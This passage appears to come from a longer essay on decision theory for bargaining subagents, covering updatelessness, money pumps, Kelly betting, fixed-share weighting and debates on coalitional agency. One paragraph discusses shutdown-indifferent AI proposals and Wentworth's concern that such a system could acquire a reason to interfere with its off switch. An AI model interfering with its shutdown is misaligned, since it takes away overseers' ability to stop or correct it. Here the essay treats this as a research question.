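Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) uses a repeated version of the counterfactual mugging puzzle to examine how long an agent should act on possibilities it has already ruled out. A reliable predictor called Omega tosses a coin, which lands tails. Omega asks you for $100 and explains that on heads it would have given you a large sum if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. Before the toss, you would have wanted to be someone who pays. Omega then returns every week with the same request about the same toss. An updateless agent pays forever, but Demski expects that by the hundredth week you would feel foolish for giving up money for the sake of a world that never existed.

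Bob could end up in the same position. Every cake in a long series might come from one batch, and he might have agreed at the start to give up all of them if the batch was red, in exchange for cake if it was green. If the batch is red, he gives up cake every week and gets nothing in return.

Demski's later essay *Geometric UDT* proposes a compromise in which an agent's hypotheses make a single Nash bargain over everything the agent will ever do. The disagreement point is what the agent would do if it updated on evidence, so each hypothesis is guaranteed, at the time of the bargain, at least the expected utility it would have had from an agent that updates.

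In Demski's example, a machine doesn't yet know whether its makers value rainbows or puppies, and each is 50% likely. It can soon learn the answer. Rainbows are easier to make, so a world full of them is worth 100 if the makers value rainbows, while a world full of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. If, under either set of values, what the machine would have done had the other set been the real one matters as much as what it actually does, an updateless maximizer of expected utility makes rainbows whatever it learns. The makers then get no puppies even if they want them. The machine chooses this policy because it has an expected value of 100, compared with 95 for making what the makers turn out to want.

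Under the bargain, the machine makes what its makers want. This scores 100 for the rainbow hypothesis and 90 for the puppy hypothesis, and no other plan is better for both. An expected-utility maximizer with a different prior could still choose the same plan, as Demski points out in contrasting the proposal with Garrabrant's. That prior gives puppies a 10/19 chance, which makes the plan tie with making only rainbows or only puppies.

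A reader objected that if both sets of values give both situations equal weight, the machine should make rainbows, which take less to make. Demski replied that the makers have one true set of values, even if they can't yet state it, and that the bargain is safer for whichever set that is. Demski acknowledges a weakness in the proposal. If two hypotheses have exactly opposite preferences, neither can gain unless the other loses. The product of gains is then zero for every plan that leaves both at least as well off as the fallback, so the bargain ranks a plan that helps all the other hypotheses no higher than one that helps nobody.

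Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, sees no sign so far of a fully satisfactory way to make an agent updateless, and doubts that updatelessness would greatly improve bargaining between agents anyway.

### Committees that pass up gains

In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth argues that a committee without a common plan is safe from money pumps if every member can veto changes. Each change the committee accepts leaves every member at least as well off, so no series of changes can return it to where it started with less money. Wentworth also shows that such a committee can represent any agent's preferences as long as they aren't circular, even if the agent has no preference between some of its options.

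An agent that is safe from sure losses can still miss sure gains. Nate Soares and Wentworth debated an example in which someone offers Alice and Bob two trades. The first takes a pepper from Alice and gives Bob two mushrooms. The second gives Alice three peppers and takes two mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first trade and Bob vetoes the second. If they had accepted both and Alice had then given Bob a pepper, each would have had one more pepper and as many mushrooms as before.

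Soares argued that members who value resources will find a way to collect such gains, even if they can't pay each other. For example, Alice and Bob might know that they will be offered one of two equally likely deals. One gives Alice $1 million and costs Bob $1, and the other does the reverse. They can agree beforehand to accept whichever deal they are offered. Wentworth said this argument changed his view somewhat, and he and David Lorell later argued in *Why Not Subagents?* that contracts of this kind fill in a committee's missing preferences until it acts like a single maximizer.

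When subagents have different beliefs, the effect of a contract depends on what it is about. The agreement over the $1 million benefits both sides at a shared probability of 50%, so it satisfies the no-betting condition, and a group that protects its members' shares can sign it. Alice and Bob's bet on the cake is also a contract, but it removes the protection of their shares. A group can therefore get many of the gains that Soares describes without letting its members bet on their disagreements, but it has to distinguish between the two kinds of contract.

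### Whether missing preferences cost anything

Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) argues that an agent can avoid losses without having complete preferences. Suppose someone can't rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album, even when a dollar is added to the egg. They might swap the egg and a dollar for the album, and later swap the album for the egg alone. They would then have lost a dollar, but their preferences didn't force them to make both swaps. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. Someone who follows it can take the album, but won't then swap it for the egg without the dollar.

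Thornley proves that the policy never requires agents to act against their preferences, as long as their strict preferences are transitive, they know which trades are coming, and they can work out what they would do later. Petersen proves similar results for a wider range of cases, including decisions under uncertainty. Petersen thinks Wentworth and Lorell reached their conclusion by assuming an agent that looks only one step ahead and leaves its default only for something it strictly prefers.

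Wentworth replied to Petersen that the agent still ends up acting as if its preferences were complete. It picks one acceptable plan at the start, perhaps arbitrarily, and from then on behaves like a maximizer that wanted that plan. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will eat the hay, but this doesn't show that it prefers hay to water. It may choose the water tomorrow.

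Wentworth and Petersen were discussing Thornley's proposal for AI systems that neither resist nor seek being switched off, because they have no preference between being shut down earlier or later. Wentworth worried that such a system would behave like two subagents, one for each state of the off switch, who might trade with each other and so give the system a reason to interfere with the switch. Petersen answered that Thornley's proposal includes further conditions to prevent this. Wentworth's point seems more important for a subagent that wants a protected share, because if the group's plan leaves Bob without cake, it matters little to him that the group could have chosen a different one.

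### What carries over to different beliefs

Wentworth left uncertainty out of the argument for committees, and conjectured that an unexploitable system facing uncertainty could be described as a committee of Bayesian maximizers. Even if that is true, such a committee can sometimes be exploited. Alice and Bob form one, and together they lose 7/18 of a cake because neither has a reason to veto the outsider's deals. The veto protects each member's expected utility, but not what the members own between them. If Bob updates by Bayes' rule and never accepts a change that lowers his expected utility at the time, then the whole series of changes can't lower his expected utility as judged by his original beliefs.

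Petersen's proofs assume a single precise set of beliefs, so they don't directly cover subagents with different priors, but one part extends to them. If every subagent would prefer to change course after some later event, and each had thought that event possible, then each would have preferred from the start a plan that included the change. So a plan that is Pareto-optimal by the subagents' priors never reaches a point where they all want to abandon it. If each can veto a departure from the plan, the group can follow it to the end without outside enforcement. The couple would go to Atlanta because Alice would veto Boston. She would also veto sharing a red cake with Bob after he had lost the bet.

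Thornley's defence doesn't help a group that ranks its options by the product of expected gains. The product ranks every pair of options, so the group's preferences are complete. The group's problem is that its ranking changes after the evidence arrives. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson offers a separate money pump against agents who violate the independence axiom. Thornley points out that this argument assumes complete preferences, so an agent without them might escape it. The couple's preferences are complete, so they need Garrabrant's reply or Alice's veto.

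Even a successful money pump shows only that an agent would accept certain trades if someone offered them. The philosopher Adam Bales examines the argument that advanced AI systems will maximize expected utility because they will otherwise be exploitable, and he rejects both of its main claims. The first is that an agent can be money-pumped if it violates any condition of expected utility theory. For the condition called continuity, the nearest equivalent to a money pump is getting the agent to pay a penny to avoid a risk, however tiny the risk becomes, which isn't a sure loss. The second is that a highly capable system will not be exploitable.

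An outsider who wants 7/18 of Alice and Bob's cake has to find out what each of them believes, reach them separately, and act before they make the bet themselves. Collecting a sure gain can be just as hard for the group. Soares expects very capable systems to manage it, but he agreed with Wentworth that many existing systems are even worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding money pumps. Wentworth's examples included financial markets, whose traders coordinate poorly, and the pancreas and thalamus, which are unlikely to start making side payments.

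## Whether competition would remove the bargaining

A group that nobody can exploit may still lose out to its rivals. Its wealth could grow more slowly than theirs, it could be a less attractive ally, or its subagents could give up bargaining and appoint a leader.

It isn't obvious what counts as losing the competition. *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* is an essay on whether all minds tend to become expected-utility maximizers. In the comments, one reader called it self-evident that agents who care only about the distant future will outcompete the rest, if outcompeting means having more effect on the distant future. The essay's author replied that such an agent might do best by creating agents unlike itself. For example, an agent that only wanted to map one branch of mathematics might get more done by creating researchers who love mathematics in general, because they would need less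 supervision. This would serve its goal, but agents like it might become rare. Wealth is easier to measure, and a group that falls far enough behind in wealth will have little effect on the future by any definition.

### What a permanent share costs

Suppose a coin lands heads 80% of the time and a group can bet on every toss at even odds. One subagent has the right probability, while the other thinks the coin is fair. If each were alone and followed Kelly betting, the first would stake 60% of its money on heads each time, and the second would never bet.

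Now suppose each controls half of the group's money, and they restore the equal split before every toss. This is half-Kelly betting, so the group acts on their average credence of 65% and stakes 30% of its money. After 100 tosses with 80 heads, a Kelly bettor who started with $1 and used the right probability would have about $235 million. The group would have about $1.04 million, about 1/225 as much.

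We can work out the cost of any other share in the same way. If the group acts on a probability *q* of heads, each bet costs it on average

0.8 × ln(0.8/*q*) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/(1 − *q*))

in the natural logarithm of its wealth, compared with the Kelly bettor. For equal shares, *q* is 65% and the cost is 0.054. If the mistaken subagent has a permanent share of only 20%, *q* is 74% and the cost falls to 0.0099, which amounts to a factor of about 2.7 after 100 bets. For a 10% share the cost is 0.0026. Halving a small share cuts its cost to roughly a quarter, so modest guarantees are cheap for a while. But the cost keeps compounding, and after 1,000 bets the 20% share would have made the group poorer by a factor of about 20,000.

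A group that starts with equal weights and updates them by Bayes' rule does exactly as well as if each subagent took half the money and bet alone, so it always has at least half as much money as the Kelly bettor. After 100 bets it is only about a third richer than the group with the 20% guarantee, but after 1,000 bets it is about 10,000 times richer.

All of these losses come from disagreement about the facts. Two subagents that agree about the coin but want to spend the winnings differently can place the same bets as a single Kelly bettor and divide the proceeds. A group can therefore protect a goal without growing more slowly, provided it bases its investments on one forecast.

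The figures also assume that each subagent controls money and bets it by Kelly's rule. A fresh Nash bargain before every toss could do much worse. Suppose both subagents value every dollar equally and get nothing without a deal. The one that thinks the coin is fair is indifferent between all bets at even odds, so the product of expected gains is largest when the group stakes everything on heads. The group would then lose all its money the first time the coin landed tails.

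### When the coin changes

Suppose the coin becomes fair after the first 100 tosses. By then the Bayesian group considers the well-informed subagent 235 million times as likely to be right as the other. Each fair toss lowers the logarithm of those odds by about 0.223 on average, so the group needs about 86 more tosses to return to equal weights.

By that time it has also lost all its winnings. The half of the money belonging to the believer in a fair coin never changes in value, so the weights are equal again only when the other half has fallen back to its starting value. The table shows what $1 becomes under each rule if 43 of the 86 fair tosses land heads.

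| Rule | After 100 tosses of the biased coin | After 86 more tosses of the fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| Always act on 80% | $235 million | $1.09 |
| Start equal, update by Bayes' rule | $117 million | $1.04 |
| Permanent 20% share for the fair-coin view | $87 million | $1,100 |
| Permanent equal shares | $1.04 million | $18,000 |
| Fixed share, with α = 1/185 | at least $69 million | at least $117,000 |

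The larger the permanent share, the less the group had after the first 100 tosses and the more it had at the end. Fixed share, the rule that takes part of every subagent's weight and redistributes it equally, did better than all the others after the change. Its figures are minimums, whatever the order of heads and tails.

They follow from a bound on *regret*, which here means the shortfall in the logarithm of wealth compared with a chosen benchmark. Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, restate the bound that Herbster and Warmuth proved for fixed share. The benchmark divides the tosses into *m* periods and uses the best subagent in each. With *n* subagents and *t* tosses, the regret is at most

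*m* ln(*n*) + (*m* − 1) ln(1/α) + (*t* − *m*) ln(1/(1 − α))

The first term comes from not knowing which subagent is best in each period, and the others come from not knowing when the periods change. In the example, the benchmark bets on the 80% view for 100 tosses and then stops betting, so it keeps all $235 million. With two periods, two subagents and 186 tosses, the regret is at most about 7.6, which is a factor of about 2,000.

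The choice of benchmark matters as much as the bound. *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (2026) argues that comparing a forecaster with the single best expert is too coarse when the best expert changes over time. In the coin example, neither subagent would have more than $1.09 after all 186 tosses, so even the Bayesian group does well compared with the better of the two.

But α = 1/185 is the best choice only because we knew there would be one change in 186 tosses. With α = 0.1, the bound guarantees just 2 cents, although the group would probably do much better than that. Koolen and de Rooij point out that with the right α, regret grows only with the logarithm of time, while a wrong one can add to it in every round. *Safe Portfolio Learning from Untrusted Predictions* (2026), which applies fixed share to investment, treats the right α as unknowable in advance. Its method runs several versions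 with different values of α and combines them, which adds some overhead.

The rule that did best in the table also gives the minority view the least protection of any rule with a floor. With α = 1/185 and two subagents, each subagent's guaranteed weight before each toss is only about 0.3%. That is enough for an opinion to regain weight quickly when the world changes, but it gives the opinion little influence until then.

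### Learners that compete in a market

Economists have long argued that markets drive out traders with wrong beliefs. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, study a market in which different kinds of learner invest and reinvest their earnings. They prove that a trader keeps a lasting share of the wealth only if its regret never exceeds any competitor's by more than a fixed amount.

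Some learning methods need no prior and have regret that grows only with the logarithm of time, yet even they lose nearly all their wealth to a Bayesian who started with a finite list of hypotheses that included the right one. A group that guarantees a permanent share to a mistaken subagent does far worse. If the market never changes and some rival has the right hypothesis, the group's regret grows in proportion to time and its wealth relative to the rival's shrinks exponentially toward zero.

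Easley and colleagues prove that a Bayesian without the right hypothesis converges on the nearest wrong one and keeps losing, even if a mixture of its hypotheses would have done better. For example, the coin might land heads 65% of the time, which is between the two subagents' estimates. After 100 tosses with 65 heads, the group with permanent equal shares turns $1 into about $97, while the Bayesian group comes to trust the fair-coin view, stops betting and ends up with about 61 cents.

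Such mistakes can take a long time to show. In one of the paper's simulations, the more likely of two states occurred 70% of the time. A Bayesian whose closest hypothesis was 80% competed with a slower learner whose hypotheses included 70%. The slower learner held almost all the wealth in the second half of the million rounds, but the Bayesian often held half the wealth during the first 10,000. A rival that judged the two by their early results could easily have copied the wrong one.

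A single change in the world can also greatly worsen a Bayesian's performance. In the paper's example, one state occurs 75% of the time in the first two thirds of the rounds and 25% of the time in the rest. The Bayesian typically still favours the old hypothesis at the end. Easley and colleagues propose adding 1/*t*² to every hypothesis's weight after the update in round *t*, then rescaling the weights to sum to 1. They prove that, with high probability, regret then stays below a constant if nothing changes, and grows only with the logarithm of time if the world switches a fixed number of times between hypotheses on the list.

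This floor shrinks quickly, to about one in 10,000 after 100 rounds and one in a million after 1,000. In the coin example, it would still cut the average time to restore equal weights from 86 tosses to about 41 at most. So a group can keep some weight on every hypothesis and still compete with rivals who know the truth, as long as it lets the weight on hypotheses that predict badly fall to almost nothing. A subagent that bargained for a real say in each decision would get almost nothing from such a floor.

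The results apply to competitors whose gains compound. Easley and colleagues note that in auctions or retail pricing, a slow learner may keep earning something each period without being driven out, unless its profits determine how much it can spend later. A person with steady wages is also at less risk of being driven out than an investment fund, because next month's income doesn't depend on winning this month's bets.

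### Imprecise credences in a betting test

Agents with imprecise credences also retain minority opinions, because under the usual rule no member of the credal committee loses standing for predicting badly. Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, compared such agents with ordinary Bayesians in computer simulations. In each round, a player sees four tosses of a coin and can then bet on the next toss. Each test uses the same coin for 1,000 rounds.

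The best player, called Stan, initially treats every possible bias of the coin as equally likely. An imprecise player starts with a range of priors, from strongly favoring heads to strongly favoring tails. It ranks bets by adding three quarters of the best expected payoff in the range to one quarter of the worst. This player did as well as Stan with fair or moderately biased coins, but worse when the coin landed heads 10% or 90% of the time.

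In one of the paper's examples, a coin has landed heads in eight of nine tosses. A bet on heads costs 0.7, a bet on tails costs 0.3, and either pays 1 if it wins. Stan's credence in heads is about 82%, so Stan bets on heads. The imprecise player's credence still ranges from about 8% to 98%, and its optimistic rule leads it to bet on tails. If the coin really lands heads 90% of the time, the tails bet loses 0.2 on average.

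Peden and colleagues also tried a version that drops any prior under which the evidence was less than three quarters as probable as under the best prior. It performed no better. An earlier paper, *The Ambiguity Dilemma for Imprecise Bayesians*, describes a choice between representing uncertainty well and making good decisions.

The test is evidence against keeping a very wide range of opinions at full strength, but it isn't a test of bargaining. If subagents with the two most extreme priors bargained in the same example and could always fall back on not betting, they would not bet, because one would expect to lose by betting on heads and the other by betting on tails. They would miss Stan's profit but avoid the imprecise player's loss. The coin also never changes during a test, so a player gains nothing by keeping opinions that might become useful later.

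### Whether a bargaining group makes a worse ally

A group can also lose influence because others combine against it. In the discussion of *Coalitional agency*, Dai worried that if expected-utility maximizers can merge easily, other agents will have a reason to become maximizers too, either to join a winning coalition or to defend themselves against one. Dai expected that many, including humans, would do so before they fully understood what their utility functions should be.

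Ngo first thought that agents with explicit utility functions would not be competitive enough for this to matter much, just as hand-written symbolic AI can't compete with deep learning. But he then thought of cases that support Dai. Companies have a fairly explicit goal, maximizing shareholder value, which makes it easier for them to raise money and merge. Royal marriages could unite countries, as in Spain, because the royals' simple interests stood in for everyone else's complicated ones. And if a small council came to decide the future of advanced AI, a dictator could bring a country into the coalition in return for a seat, while a democracy might be divided over giving its current leader so much power.

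Ngo concluded that merging depends more on whether others can understand an agent's goals than on whether it maximizes expected utility. On this view, a bargaining group can make itself a better ally by publishing its members' utility functions, their weights and the disagreement point. The group would still be harder to predict than a maximizer, because how much each member's utility counts in the group's choices depends on the available options.

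Alice and Bob could also join a larger merger as two separate parties, without combining their goals first, but this would not preserve their bargaining. If the merged agent must be Pareto-optimal by its members' own beliefs, then by Critch and Russell's theorem, weight shifts towards whoever predicts best. Alice and Bob would then be betting with their new partners as well as with each other. To keep their shares, they would need partners willing to accept a less efficient agreement.

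Dai also doubted that the human form of agency would be the best for building coalitions, and thought the pressure to simplify would grow as AIs explored more alternatives. Ngo answered that the universe is big enough to leave plenty of room for deals that benefit everyone. Most existing agents don't want much simpler goals, so they have a reason to cooperate to limit this kind of competition. Ngo also proposed a "generational contract", under which powerful agents keep spending some of their resources on the values of their weaker ancestors, so that each generation has less reason to fight the next.

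Another reader agreed that agents probably don't need to simplify their goals to compete. An AI could keep humans alive and give them resources later without first working out everything they want. But the reader was not persuaded by the argument from the size of the universe, because someone who values resources linearly always values twice the resources twice as much. Ngo's appeal to cooperation is also weak in one respect, because if most agents agree not to simplify their goals, one that breaks the agreement may gain even more by doing so. The agents would need some way to detect and deter this.

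### Whether the subagents would choose a leader

The AI researcher Cole Wyeth accepted that subagents that Nash bargain can form a coalition that isn't an expected-utility maximizer, but thought such a coalition was unstable and might collapse even without outside pressure. The subagents might randomly pick a leader, who would then run the coalition as an ordinary maximizer.

Ngo replied that choosing a leader at random is very far from the Pareto frontier, and the cake example supports this. The leader takes the whole cake, so a fair draw is worth 15 to each of Alice and Bob, and both would prefer an even split, which is worth 20 to each. But the bet on the cake's colour is worth 27 to each. If they can change their rule before the box is opened, they have good reason to go back to betting and none to choose a leader at random.

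The cake example supports Ngo partly because the second half is worth less to its owner than the first. If value rose in proportion to the amount of cake, each half would be worth 15 and they would lose nothing by the draw. The same is true of any fixed quantity that people value linearly. Dai's example of the paperclip and staple makers supports Wyeth even more strongly, because a coin toss is the best bargain they can make.

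The time and effort spent bargaining can also make a randomly chosen leader the better arrangement. With the original values, this happens only if bargaining reduces each subagent's payoff by more than 5, but with linear values any reduction is enough. The case for a leader is therefore strongest when subagents face many decisions that each matter little compared with the effort of negotiating them. Even then, they could avoid much of that effort by taking turns or dividing responsibilities, without giving one of them permanent control.

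The loser of the draw would also have to accept the result, and Ngo points out in *Coalitional agency* that they would have a strong incentive to break the deal. Ngo agreed with Wyeth that coalitions are somewhat unstable, just as countries often fall into dictatorship, but added that countries that do tend to be overtaken by those that don't. Another commenter thought this would last only until AI could do most human work, after which dictatorships might catch up or pull ahead. The analogy is weak for a single mind in any case, because a neglected hypothesis can't strike or emigrate as citizens can when a ruler ignores them.

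*Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* suggests economies as a possible example of something that becomes more powerful over time without a fixed utility function. People who care about a particular risk spend money preparing for it, so they have less influence if it never happens. The chance of the event therefore changes what the economy does even when the event doesn't occur, which violates the independence axiom in the same way as the couple's chance of moving to California. The essay's author doesn't know how an economy would protect itself against invaders, thieves or people who manipulate its central bank, but is equally unsure how a maximizer would stop parts of itself from acquiring new goals. Even if economies last, they give little support to guaranteed shares, because their members can go bankrupt.

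### Whether subagents turn into parts of a machine

Wyeth expected strong optimization to turn most subagents into something like gears. One example was the Portuguese man o' war, a colony of small organisms that do different jobs and can't survive alone. They work together so closely that people mistake the colony for a single jellyfish. Wyeth granted that an agent might need several incompatible models of the world, but argued that it shouldn't want them to fight each other.

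Ngo answered that an agent that can't plan perfectly needs subagents that can object to a plan in their own terms. One subagent may have worked out a clever, convoluted plan, while another can't find the flaw but has learned from experience that such plans fail. The chess program Stockfish can ignore ordinary chess wisdom because it calculates so many moves ahead, but Ngo thought that even AIs well beyond human ability would be far from planning that well in the real world. On this view, coalitions and ideal maximizers would behave alike only in the limit of perfect planning.

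Wyeth later became less confident that Bayesian reasoning is a complete theory of intelligence, partly because of doubt that an agent can ever have an exactly correct hypothesis about a world that contains it. This matters because Easley and colleagues found that a Bayesian without a correct hypothesis can keep losing to a more flexible learner. Wyeth still wasn't convinced that coalitions were the answer. The coin example doesn't settle that disagreement, because although the group gains by mixing two opinions when the truth lies between them, a single forecaster with no internal factions could use the same mixture.

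Wyeth also appealed to machine-learning practice, arguing that the best reinforcement-learning agents are not ten agents glued together and that mixture-of-experts models, which contain many specialized subnetworks, did not seem worthwhile. Ngo chose not to argue about these examples because he and Wyeth had such different intuitions about them.

The remark about mixture-of-experts models has not held up. DeepSeek-V3 (2024), Moonshot's Kimi K2 (2025), OpenAI's gpt-oss models (2025) and Kimi K2.5 (2026) all use this design. Its main attraction is saving computation. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters but uses about 32 billion of them to process each token, which is a word or part of a word.

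But the experts in these models don't bargain. A small component called a router sends each token to a few experts and combines their outputs. Training adjusts the router and the experts together to improve the same overall result, so the experts have no goals of their own, no disagreement point and no veto. Developers often add a mechanism that spreads the tokens more evenly, because otherwise the router may send most of them to a few experts and leave the others poorly trained. This mechanism is only a little like a guaranteed share in bargaining, because it guarantees an expert some work but no influence over what the model is trained to achieve. The success of these models therefore removes one of Wyeth's examples, but it doesn't give Ngo a new one.
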